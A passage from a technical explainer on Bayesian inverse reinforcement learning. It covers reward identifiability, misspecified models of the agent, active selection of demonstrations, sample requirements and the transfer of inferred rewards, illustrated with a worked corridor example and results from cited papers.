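| 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.656 | 0 / −0.154 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.729 | 0 / −0.171 | 0.702 |
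| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.810 | 0 / −0.190 | 0.721 |

The new reward describes an agent that has no goal but dislikes stepping left, slightly more so in each cell further to the right. Even with a million recorded walks, the observer could not tell which agent this is, so the answer depends on the prior. A Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each move favours, by about 1.5 to 1, the agent that dislikes stepping left, because a single reward of 1 is less probable under it than several small ones. A prior under which most moves earn exactly nothing would favour the agent with a goal.

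Many different rewards can produce the same policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for a maximum-entropy agent, any value function is consistent with the observed policy under exactly one reward. A grid of 64 cells with four actions has 256 unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each cell must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 192 independent numbers, which leaves 64 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each cell. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to econometric work by Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

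### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data of various kinds. It lets the reward depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action.

| What the observer knows exactly | What stays open |
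|---|---|
| The optimal Q-values | How an action's expected reward divides among the states it can lead to |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent | That division, and any potential shaping |
| Every optimal action in every state | All of the above, and how much worse the other actions are |
| How often a noisy judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another, for stretches of any length | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
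| Which stretch an error-free judge prefers | At least the scale of the reward, and in some environments much more |

The agent's mistakes are useful because their frequency shows how much worse the wrong actions are. Noisy judgements are likewise more informative than error-free ones, which show only how the options rank. If a judge errs more often when two options are close in value, the error rate also shows how large the difference is. But this advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed Boltzmann form, and on enough repeated judgements to measure each probability.

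Behaviour does not determine the scale of the reward if β is unknown, even when the form of the noise is known. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged if the task never ends. If the agent can end the task, as in the corridor, adding a positive constant may give it a reason to stay.

Much of the ambiguity doesn't matter for planning in the environment where the observer watched the agent, because rewards that differ only by shaping rank all policies identically there. A planner that used the dislike of stepping left would still walk to the right-hand end. This guarantee fails in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that the inferred reward can be arbitrary for every action whose consequences have changed, although their proof relies on allowing rewards to depend on the next state.

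### Watching in more than one environment

An observer can separate two rewards by watching the agent in a changed environment, as with the key and the door, or by watching a second agent that has the same reward but a different discount factor. Suppose the second agent has γ = 0.5. If it wants the goal, its options in cell 6 are worth 1 and 0.25, and it steps right with probability 0.98. If it only dislikes stepping left, it can avoid all future losses by never stepping left, so its discount factor has no effect and the probability stays at 0.72.

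Cao and colleagues proved that two such agents are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided that their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. The corridor fails this condition. Suppose the reward is 1.45 for entering cell 1, 3 or 5, −1.4 for entering cell 2, 4 or 6, and 2 for entering cell 7. For the agent with γ = 0.9, the options in cell 4 are now worth 1.81 and 1.656, each exactly 1 more than before, so the agent behaves as if only the goal were rewarded. It behaves this way in every other cell too, as does the agent with γ = 0.5. The pattern stays hidden because every walk alternates between odd and even cells. A third discount factor would expose it, as would a cell where the agent could stand still.

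Meeting the condition may not be enough in practice. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer has to solve a system of linear equations that may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the measured action probabilities become large errors in the reward. This would happen if two environments barely differed. An observer who can choose the environments does better. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number of environments needed to find a reward on d states to within an error ε grows only with log(d/ε), so doubling the number of states adds a fixed number of environments. All these results require the reward to stay the same from one environment to the next.

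Fixing part of the reward by assumption is quicker. Economists, who call the same problem dynamic discrete choice, sometimes assume that they know the reward of one action in every state. If the corridor's observer assumed that stepping right always earns 0, the only reward that fits would be one that penalises stepping left. That reward would reproduce the agent's behaviour perfectly but still be wrong, because the last step right earns 1. Rawat and Rust (2026) warn in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a false restriction can fit the data perfectly while giving wrong rewards and wrong predictions about changed conditions. Some predictions are the same under every reward that fits, so an observer can rely on them without knowing which reward is true.

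### A task finished on the last day

So far the observer has known exactly how the agent turns rewards into actions. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a case where the observer lacks this knowledge. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, for an immediate reward of −1, or wait, for a reward of 0. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. A rational Alice would do the work on the first day or not at all, but the simulated Alice waits until the last possible day to do it.

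Steinhardt and Evans compared two observers. One assumed that Alice chooses optimally apart from random slips, and inferred R together with the rate of slips. After six days of waiting, this observer was very confident that R was less than the cost of the work, meaning that Alice didn't care enough about the paper to do it. When she finished the paper, the estimate of R jumped back to little more than its prior mean, because the observer now attributed her behaviour over all nine days to a high rate of slips.

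The other observer allowed that Alice might discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt) instead of γ^t. This observer never became confident that Alice didn't care.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse a preference as time passes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefit (30). With k = 1, a reward t steps away is divided by 1 + t, so the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start and buying looks worthwhile. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better. Someone who sticks to plans exercises, someone who doesn't foresee the change of mind pays and goes home, and someone who does foresee it never buys. The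 same reward and discount function therefore allow three behaviours. Skalse and Abate proved that for agents with non-exponential discounting, behaviour generally does not contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the observer's model of the agent is right. Behaviour does contain enough information if the agent discounts exponentially and chooses with Boltzmann noise.

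An observer can also be wrong about what the agent knows. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they like walks. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, notes more generally that if the model leaves out part of the state, the learned reward can include the effects of the traveller's beliefs and constraints.

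### Which errors are tolerable

Some false assumptions do little harm. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality, and knows the whole policy, will infer a reward with the right optimal policy as long as the agent takes its best actions most often in every state, whatever the pattern of its mistakes. An agent that chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time, whether the stakes are high or low, would satisfy this condition. To get the ranking of all policies right as well, the observer can be wrong only about β. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has neither guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

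Alice does not meet even the looser condition, because she takes the worse action on eight of the nine days. Even frequent random mistakes are less dangerous than consistently choosing wrongly in particular states.

The later paper by Skalse and Abate that measured the effect of a wrong discount factor has similar results for other errors, and a tiny error in the observer's transition probabilities can do as much harm. Suppose the observer thinks that an action leads to each of two states with probability 0.5. A reward of 1,000 for reaching one and −1,000 for reaching the other averages 0, so the observer can add it without changing the predicted behaviour. If the real probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, the average is 2, enough to outweigh a goal worth 1. This too is a worst case that requires enormous rewards.

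They also proved that if the observed action probabilities differ at all from what the model would produce, the inferred reward may rank policies in the opposite order to the true one. For example, suppose an agent slightly prefers the left end of the corridor and would step left 50.1 per cent of the time, but a habit of turning right lowers this to 49.9 per cent. The best explanation of its behaviour is then a slight preference for the right end. A Bayesian observer would rightly remain undecided after a thousand recorded steps, but after ten million it would be wrongly sure that the agent prefers the right end.

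### Why simplicity cannot separate wants from mistakes

A natural response is to learn the agent's biases from the same behaviour, with a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this cannot work. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including every bias. The observer sees only the result. For any reward at all, some planner turns it into exactly the observed behaviour. Applied to Alice, their argument allows at least these five explanations:

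| What Alice wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To have the paper finished | She discounts hyperbolically |
| Whatever she does on each day | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid whatever she does on each day | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing | She acts this way whatever her reward is |
| Not to have the paper finished | She reverses her reward, then plans like the hyperbolic discounter |

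Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the reward and the planner. Running the planner on the reward yields the behaviour, so the pair can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The second, third and fourth explanations come close to that minimum, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra instructions. The explanation most people would accept probably needs more, since it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The last explanation is the first with two signs changed, so it is almost as simple.

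Watching Alice in more environments doesn't help, because each explanation can account for whatever she does there. The step from human biases to longer programs is less certain than the rest of the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with examples and call it a conjecture. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on it. If reversing both signs adds five bits to the program, a prior that halves with every extra bit favours the sensible explanation by 32 to 1. But that ratio depends on the programming language, and Alice's behaviour can't change it.

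Ordinary IRL avoids the problem by assuming a planner. For Alice, assuming Boltzmann rationality with a positive β rules out the last three explanations and keeps the second, but it also rules out the first, which is the true one in the simulation.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to infer specific biases along with the reward, as Alice's second observer did. This works if the real bias is among those the observer considers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments in which wrong models of the agent led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them. It also cites an attempt to learn the planner itself from data, which ran into serious practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate expect that no model of human behaviour will ever be free of error.

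This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a short list of plausible biases excludes planners that reverse every goal. They call such exclusions normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and the observer cannot learn them from behaviour alone. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. For example, they can conclude that Alice wanted to finish without first proving that she isn't systematically sabotaging herself. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore suggest looking for the smallest set of assumptions that would let an observer infer the rest.

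*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to collect behaviour on tasks with known rewards and learn a direct mapping from behaviour to reward. An experimenter could pay Alice a fixed sum to fill in a dull form within nine days, and see how long she waits. If she puts this off too, her delay over her paper is weaker evidence of how much she cares about it. The method works only if she procrastinates in the same way when she pursues her own goals, and if the payment is her main reason for filling in the form.

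Observers can also ask Alice to compare stretches of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two kinds of data narrows the possibilities whenever each rules out rewards that the other leaves open. Alice's comparisons could eliminate the shaping that her actions leave open. But her answers are behaviour too, and interpreting them requires assuming that she tends to prefer what she says she prefers. That seems safer than assuming that she never procrastinates.

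For some purposes the observer doesn't need to identify the reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats all the agent's beliefs about the world as uncertain, including those about cause and effect. It then works out which actions the agent might take after its environment changes, under any explanation that fits its past behaviour. The set of possible actions may be too large to be useful, but it doesn't depend on picking one explanation.

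### Why a narrow posterior can be wrong

The width of a posterior shows how uncertain the observer is if the model of the agent is correct, but doesn't include the chance that the model is false. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 is heading for a prize of 10 at the right-hand end of the corridor. An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 tries to infer the size of the prize from the agent's repeated choices in cell 4. With β = 5, the agent steps right 72.6 per cent of the time. The observer's model gives the same rate for a prize of 1.27.

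| Choices observed in cell 4 | Observer's estimate of the prize | Standard deviation of the posterior, with a flat prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1.27 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | about 1.27 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1.27 | 0.003 |

The data remove the random error but not the bias. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the agent doesn't follow the assumed decision model, the reward implied by that model is still well defined but need not be the agent's own. Here, more observation only makes the estimate of that implied reward more precise.

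Checking the fit, as with an incomplete list of motives, would not help in cell 4, because the model predicts the choices there perfectly. Choices in other cells would help, because with γ = 0.9 the difference between the two Q-values should grow by 23 per cent from cell 4 to cell 6, but for this agent it grows by only 2 per cent. An observer who treats the discount factor as unknown avoids the confident mistake, but again cannot tell patience from a larger prize using cell 4 alone, so more choices there would leave the posterior wide.

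## How much behaviour must be observed?

If the observer's model of the agent is right, more recordings reduce the random error in the posterior. The number needed depends on how the observer will use the result. Choosing a good policy can take far fewer recordings than finding out what the agent wants.

### Three measures of success

Researchers judge an inferred reward in three ways. They can use it to plan a policy and measure the return that policy earns under the true reward. They can measure how much probability the method assigns to expert actions held out from training. They can also compare the inferred reward with the true one, which is usually possible only if they wrote the true reward themselves.

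The three measures can give different answers. Suppose the agent steps right three times from cell 4 in the corridor with the goal on the right, γ = 0.9 and β = 5.

| Steps seen | Return of the observer's policy, as a share of the best possible | Predicted probability of a step right from cell 4 (true value 0.68) | Probability given to the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% on average, by guessing an end | 0.50 | 0.50 |
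| 1 | 100% | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The policy can't improve after the first step, because the observer only has to favour the correct end. The predictions and the posterior are still improving two steps later. Even perfect scores on return and prediction don't guarantee that the observer has inferred the right reward, because a reward that only penalises stepping left would achieve both.

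Researchers sometimes treat success on one measure as evidence of success on another. Mandyam and colleagues use the expected value difference, the gap between the best possible return and the return of a policy planned with the inferred reward. In their simulated sepsis ward, their method had a smaller gap than AVRIL, especially with fewer than 1,000 demonstrations, and they took this as a sign of a more accurate posterior. But a smaller gap shows only that the inferred rewards led to better treatment. Unlike in most other papers, each demonstration is a single state and action, and their demonstration count excludes a separate training set.

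### Learning curves in simulated control tasks

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on three standard tasks: balancing a pole (CartPole), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). Every method they compared could match the demonstrator with enough data, so they supplied only 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories. They also kept only every 20th step in the first two tasks and every fifth in Lunar Lander, so a trajectory of 200 steps would leave 10 or 40 recorded choices respectively. They repeated each test ten times and measured the average return over 300 new episodes.

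AVRIL reached the demonstrator's level of performance in all three tasks, but some methods built only for imitation did so with fewer trajectories. Inferring a reward therefore didn't consistently reduce the number needed.

The results for QVIRL are more favourable. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in Lunar Lander and in Highway, a simulation of 30-second drives through motorway traffic. It reached expert-like returns with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, behavioural cloning or IQ-Learn, which fits a single Q-function to the demonstrations, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up by 15 trajectories in Lunar Lander and by three in Highway, but their results still varied more.

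QVIRL also gave high probability to held-out actions after a single trajectory, while the other methods overfitted at first. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that this reflects a better posterior, but a wrong reward can also produce good predictions. Part of QVIRL's early advantage may come from its prior, because they set the prior's initial scale to roughly match the size of the rewards in each task. Someone observing a real agent wouldn't know the size of its rewards.

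### Intensive-care records and Atari games

The intensive-care records that Chan and van der Schaar used contain one entry a day for each patient. The records include no reward, so the method could be judged only by its agreement with the doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics.

AVRIL's lead over the other methods was small. When predicting ventilator use, all the methods scored between 0.90 and 0.92 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chan and van der Schaar also trained a new policy using only AVRIL's inferred reward, and it did almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. The reward therefore contains most of the information needed to reproduce the doctors' decisions. This doesn't show that the reward describes what the doctors were trying to achieve, or that following it would help patients.

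The Atari experiments used 20 training trajectories per game and five held-out ones. The table gives averages with standard errors. Log-likelihoods closer to zero are better.

| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 ± 0.8 | −14.81 | 597 ± 48 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 ± 0.2 | −12.43 | 740 ± 31 | −8.99 |
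| AVRIL | −5.2 ± 9.7 | −8.79 | 658 ± 34 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 ± 0.6 | −2.09 | 701 ± 42 | −5.19 |

The difference between QVIRL's and IQ-Learn's scores was within the noise. QVIRL predicted the expert's actions much better, but the comparison favours it because its likelihood accounts for uncertainty about the Q-values, which makes its predictions less confident. The other methods' likelihoods come from a single set of Q-values. Making their predictions less confident by a constant factor, chosen on other recordings, might close part of the gap.

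QVIRL's predictions are also poor in absolute terms. If these figures are averages per action, as in the Lunar Lander and Highway tests, −2.09 means that QVIRL typically gave the expert's action a probability of 12 per cent. Both games normally offer six actions, so guessing uniformly would give 17 per cent. A program can evidently play Pong well without predicting the expert's moves, perhaps because many moves hardly affect the score. In the same game, AVRIL predicted the expert better than IQ-Learn did but played far worse.

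### Choosing where to ask

An observer may need fewer demonstrations if it can choose where they begin. In active learning, it picks a starting state, asks the expert for a demonstration from there, updates the posterior and picks again. One rule, which Bajgar and colleagues proposed in 2025, is to choose the starting state s₀ with the largest expected information gain about the reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{r\mid D}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid r,s_0}\big[\log p(\tau\mid r,s_0)-\log p(\tau\mid s_0,D)\big]$$

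Here τ is the demonstration the expert might give. The gain is large when the rewards that are still plausible predict different demonstrations.

Suppose the corridor's observer has seen one step right and gives the right-hand goal a probability of 0.683. It can now choose any cell and observe one step the agent takes from there. To evaluate cell 2, it predicts the agent's step under each goal. An agent with the right-hand goal would step right with probability 0.651, and one with the left-hand goal would do so with probability 0.279. The overall probability of a step right is therefore 0.683 × 0.651 + 0.317 × 0.279 = 0.533.

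The observer then divides each answer's probability under the goal that produced it by the answer's overall probability, and takes the base-2 logarithm. For an agent with the right-hand goal, a step right gives log₂(0.651/0.533), or 0.29 bits, and a step left gives −0.42. For an agent with the left-hand goal, a step right gives −0.93 and a step left gives 0.63. Weighting the four figures by how often each case occurs gives an expected gain of 0.089 bits. The observer's total uncertainty about the goal is 0.90 bits, so one question should remove about a tenth of it.

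The table compares three cells with a sealed cupboard in which neither action does anything.

| Starting place | Uncertainty about the next action (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) | Loss from always going right if the goal is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.997 | 0.089 | 1.00 |
| Cell 4 | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.81 |
| Cell 6 | 0.969 | 0.090 | 0.66 |
| Cupboard | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |

The cupboard is the same kind of trap as the jail cell described earlier. Information gain avoids it and slightly favours cell 6. The risk-based rule of Brown and colleagues, which uses a high percentile of the possible losses (here the 95th), clearly favours cell 2. The left-hand goal still has a probability above 5 per cent, so that percentile is the loss in the last column.

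If the observer asks in cell 2, a step right raises the probability of the right-hand goal to 0.83, and a step left lowers it to 0.51. After three steps right in a row from cell 2, the probability of the left-hand goal would drop below 5 per cent, the 95th percentile of the loss would fall to zero, and the observer would stop asking. Brown and colleagues suggest expressing the loss as a percentage of the best possible return to make the stopping point easier to choose.

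The risk-based rule can lead the learner to ask about a choice too early in a sequence of decisions. In an example from the 2025 paper, a choice worth +2 or −2 leads to a second choice worth +10 or −10, and the learner doesn't know which action is better at either choice. The possible loss is largest at the first choice because it includes the loss from a mistake that may follow at the second. With γ = 0.9 and episodes equally likely to start at either choice, the expected loss is 10.5. Asking about the first choice reduces it to 9.5, while asking about the second reduces it to 1.

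### How many questions are enough?

The best questions for learning the reward may not be the best for improving the policy. If the corridor's observer knows that the goal is on the right but not how large the prize is, more questions could reveal the size without improving its policy. Bajgar and colleagues therefore designed a second rule, PAC-EIG. For each state, it compares the learner's action with every alternative and labels the action correct, approximately correct or wrong. It then selects the demonstration that should reveal the most about these labels.

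Measuring the learner's total loss instead would not work. Suppose the learner chooses a safe action worth 0, and knows that one of two others is worth +50 and the other −100, but not which. Either way it loses 50 compared with the best action, so it has no uncertainty about its loss, yet a demonstration would show it which action to take.

The aim is a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ its expected return is within ε of the best possible. Bajgar and colleagues proved that some question always provides a minimum amount of information until the learner has such a policy. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the expected number of questions is at most

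$$\frac{4\log 3\;|A|^3(|A|-1)^4\,|S|^2}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The result guarantees that the learner won't get stuck, but the number itself is of little practical use. In their 100-cell grid, with five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, the bound is about nine trillion questions. In the experiment, the learner had a policy of this quality after about 50.

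The version that did so well also weighted each state by how often the learner would visit it, which helped because episodes began in only two places. The unweighted version, which the theorem covers, did about as well as the risk-based rule. In a 64-cell grid where episodes could begin anywhere, the information-based rules and the risk-based rule again performed about equally.

The number of demonstrations that active learning saves depends on the task. In a grid with sparse rewards, Brown and colleagues found that random questions required 3.45 times as many demonstrations as risk-based ones to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Risk-based questions had a smaller advantage in grids where almost any demonstration was informative.

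QVIRL makes these rules usable in larger environments. In random 64-cell grids, Bajgar and colleagues allowed up to 30 questions, and the expert answered each with five steps. QVIRL learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten questions. In Lunar Lander, QVIRL started with one trajectory and received ten steps per answer. Both the information-based and the risk-based rule clearly beat random questions. But the learner chose its questions from 100 states in the expert's flights, so the experiment did not test questions about states the expert never reached.

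The theory suggests that long horizons make learning harder. In the PAC bound, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number of questions by almost 100. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert demonstrates, such as the friction of an object. The learner then needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The paper's guarantee applies only once the learner has gathered enough information, and the amount required grows with the fourth power of the horizon, so doubling the horizon raises it about 16-fold, other things being equal. Both theoretical results are upper limits, so a learner may need less data.

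### Simulated experts and short recordings

Most of the experts in these experiments are programs. QVIRL's experts choose actions by the Boltzmann formula, and QVIRL is given the exact β that produced their behaviour. The learning curves therefore show how much data the method needs when its model of the expert is correct. Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL with wrong values of β in small grids. With few demonstrations, it predicted best when β was set below its true value, which models the expert as more erratic than it really is. In general, slightly underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it.

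There is less evidence from human demonstrations. Brown and colleagues drove a simulated car themselves, using a keyboard, but had no true reward to check the result against. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a user study in which robots used a risk-based rule to decide when they had seen enough. The robots reached the performance users wanted without needing perfect demonstrations or too many of them.

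Research on imitation suggests that the number of demonstrations needed from simulated experts may not apply to people. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) found that human demonstrations differed significantly from synthetic ones and called for different training settings. One difference is that people may make different decisions in the same situation. In *SynthDemo-RL* (2026), a robot succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time after training on synthetic demonstrations and 97.7 per cent after the same training on an equal number of human ones, which shows that the number needed depends on their source.

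The recordings are also short compared with the time it takes to reach a distant goal. Five or ten steps can reveal a preference about nearby cells, but in the earlier 100-step corridor, the first ten steps favoured the goal over aimless walking by only 1.2 to 1. The full Lunar Lander and Atari trajectories are longer, but much of the reward arrives along the way, so the learner rarely has to link early actions to a single distant outcome.

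The observer can need far more data when the goal is distant. Suppose the observer wants odds of 19 to 1 for a goal worth 1 over aimless walking, and the agent follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 5. When the goal is three moves away and γ is 0.9, the observer needs about 43 recorded choices on average. When it is 100 moves away and γ is 0.99, the observer needs about 17,400 choices made at that distance, because the evidence per choice shrinks with the square of the difference between the Q-values. If the distant goal is worth 10, about 180 choices are enough. An agent that walked straight to the goal would reveal it much sooner, but at this β the simulated agent would take almost half its early steps in the wrong direction.

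## Do the inferred rewards hold in situations the agent was never seen in?

An inferred reward is most useful where there is no behaviour to copy. The learner may be doing the same task but reach states that no recording covers. The goal may stay the same while the dynamics change, so that actions have new effects. Or the task may be new because the agent has a different goal.

Suppose the agent in the corridor is a robot with two buttons, L and R, and its goal is at the right-hand end. Someone then swaps the wires so that L moves it right. A behavioural clone keeps pressing R and moves away from the goal. A planner with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal presses L three times and gets there.

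But the observer may have inferred the other reward that fits the old behaviour, which only penalises pressing L. That penalty reflects the old wiring, and a planner using it would press R forever, just like the clone.

### Planning afresh and moving to new maps

In the intensive-care experiment, a policy trained from scratch on AVRIL's inferred reward did almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. Chan and van der Schaar attribute the small gap to the difficulty of learning a policy from fixed records and an inferred reward.

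The hospital stayed the same in this test, so the test does not show that the reward would carry over to another hospital. A high reward for ventilating patients with low blood oxygen partly reflects how well the ventilators on those wards worked. If the reward were for normal blood oxygen instead, the planner would account for how well the ventilators work and could adjust for better equipment.

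Jin and colleagues tested their deep Gaussian process by learning a reward on one map of Objectworld or Binaryworld and applying it to another map with different random colours and no demonstrations. In Objectworld, the deep version led to better policies than the single-layer Gaussian process on both maps. In Binaryworld, both methods did well on the old map, but the deep version did much better on the new one. The single-layer version had evidently fitted the squares it was trained on without learning that the reward depends on the number of blue cells.

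This is good evidence of limited generalisation to new states. The rule and the features stayed the same, and Binaryworld has only 512 possible squares, so a new map probably repeats many squares from the old maps. The method also used point estimates on the new maps, so it did not flag unfamiliar squares.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the old dynamics out of the reward. Their method, AIRL, trains two networks against each other. A policy network tries to behave like the expert, while a discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert:

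$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is a learned score. If f can be any function of the state and action, training ends with f equal to the action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state. In the corridor, the advantage is much like the penalty for pressing L, so it fails when someone swaps the wires.

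Fu and colleagues therefore split the score into two parts:

$$f(s,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The reward g depends only on the state, and h captures the potential shaping. In the corridor, g should be 0 in cell 4 and h should be close to each cell's value, which is 0.729 in cell 3, 0.81 in cell 4 and 0.9 in cell 5. A step right from cell 4 then scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and a step left scores 0 + 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. The penalty for stepping left comes entirely from h, which the learner discards before planning in a new environment.

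Fu and colleagues proved that a state-only reward recovered in this way is correct up to a constant if two conditions hold. First, the true reward depends only on the state. Second, any two states can be connected by a chain in which, for each pair of neighbours, some state can lead to either one in a single step. AIRL's own guarantee also requires deterministic dynamics.

The corridor fails the linking condition because every walk alternates between odd and even cells. The earlier reward that uses this pattern depends only on the cell, yet it produces the same behaviour as the goal. If the agent could also stand still, which counts as entering the same cell again, a planner with that reward would stay in cell 5. It would earn 1.45 a step there, for a discounted total of 14.5, while walking on to the goal would earn only −1.4 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.4.

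Fu and colleagues also state that a reward can carry over to every environment only if it depends on the state alone. This is true for rewards on states and actions but too strong for rewards that also depend on the next state, because shaping based on the state the agent actually reaches leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged under any dynamics.

The researchers tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a target in a maze after a wall had moved. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached it consistently, while the versions with action-dependent rewards pushed the learner along the old, blocked path. In the other, a four-legged robot called Ant had to run forwards after they shrank and disabled two of its legs.

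| What the learner took from the original Ant | Score with two disabled legs |
|---|---|
| The policy copied by GAIL | −58.8 |
| A state-only reward from GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method | −43.4 |
| A state-only reward from AIRL | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

With AIRL's reward, the robot learned a new gait, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. The copied policy, which was nearly optimal with four working legs, did not move forwards at all. But the policy trained on AIRL's reward scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward, and these averages come from only five runs.

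A state-only reward can lead to worse performance when the environment stays the same. On the original HalfCheetah task, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 when the reward could depend on actions. One likely reason is that the true reward there includes a penalty for effort. AIRL is deep but not Bayesian, so it returns a single reward.

### How different the observed environments must be

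Watching the same kind of agent in two environments can remove the need to assume that the reward depends only on the state. The proofs described earlier assume that the observer knows each agent's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how the result can fail when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations.

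Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent wants to be in state 1. In one environment, its actions have no effect. In the other, they have a tiny effect on where it goes from state 0. The two environments differ enough to identify the reward in theory, but the opposite reward, under which the agent wants to avoid state 1, explains both sets of behaviour almost perfectly.

In a third environment, a planner can choose to stay in state 1. With γ = 0.9 and a random starting state, a planner with the true reward stays there and earns 9.5 on average, while a planner with the opposite reward leaves whenever it can and averages 5.0.

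Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are, using an angle θ. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that don't affect behaviour. If θ is zero, some change other than adding a constant is invisible in both environments, and if θ is small, some change is nearly invisible in both. They prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

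where ε̂ is how far from optimal the experts appear under the inferred reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Reducing θ from 1 radian to 0.1 makes the bound 92 times larger.

The constants in the bound are a serious problem for distant goals. For a maximum-entropy agent, the bound includes a factor of exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward, τ is the weight of the agent's bonus for randomising, and γ is the discount factor. When R and τ are both 1, this factor is about 485 million at γ = 0.9 and 7 × 10⁸⁶ at γ = 0.99. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the bound covers the worst case and might be improved.

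If the agent was observed in only one environment, the inferred reward is guaranteed to transfer only to similar environments. Part of the bound on the transfer error depends on how much the dynamics have changed, and more demonstrations do not reduce that part.

Their experiments used a grid in which wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra cell. The learner watched one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then had to plan in a south wind, or in still air with the controls shifted round. Transfer improved as the wind became stronger, because the two training environments then differed more. The experiments used between 1,000 and a million demonstrations, far more than the five short ones in the QVIRL grids. Choosing the training environments well reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Villin and colleagues proved a guarantee that holds for any new dynamics, at a rate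 that does not depend on how many environments are available to choose from.

### Inferring a new goal from one demonstration

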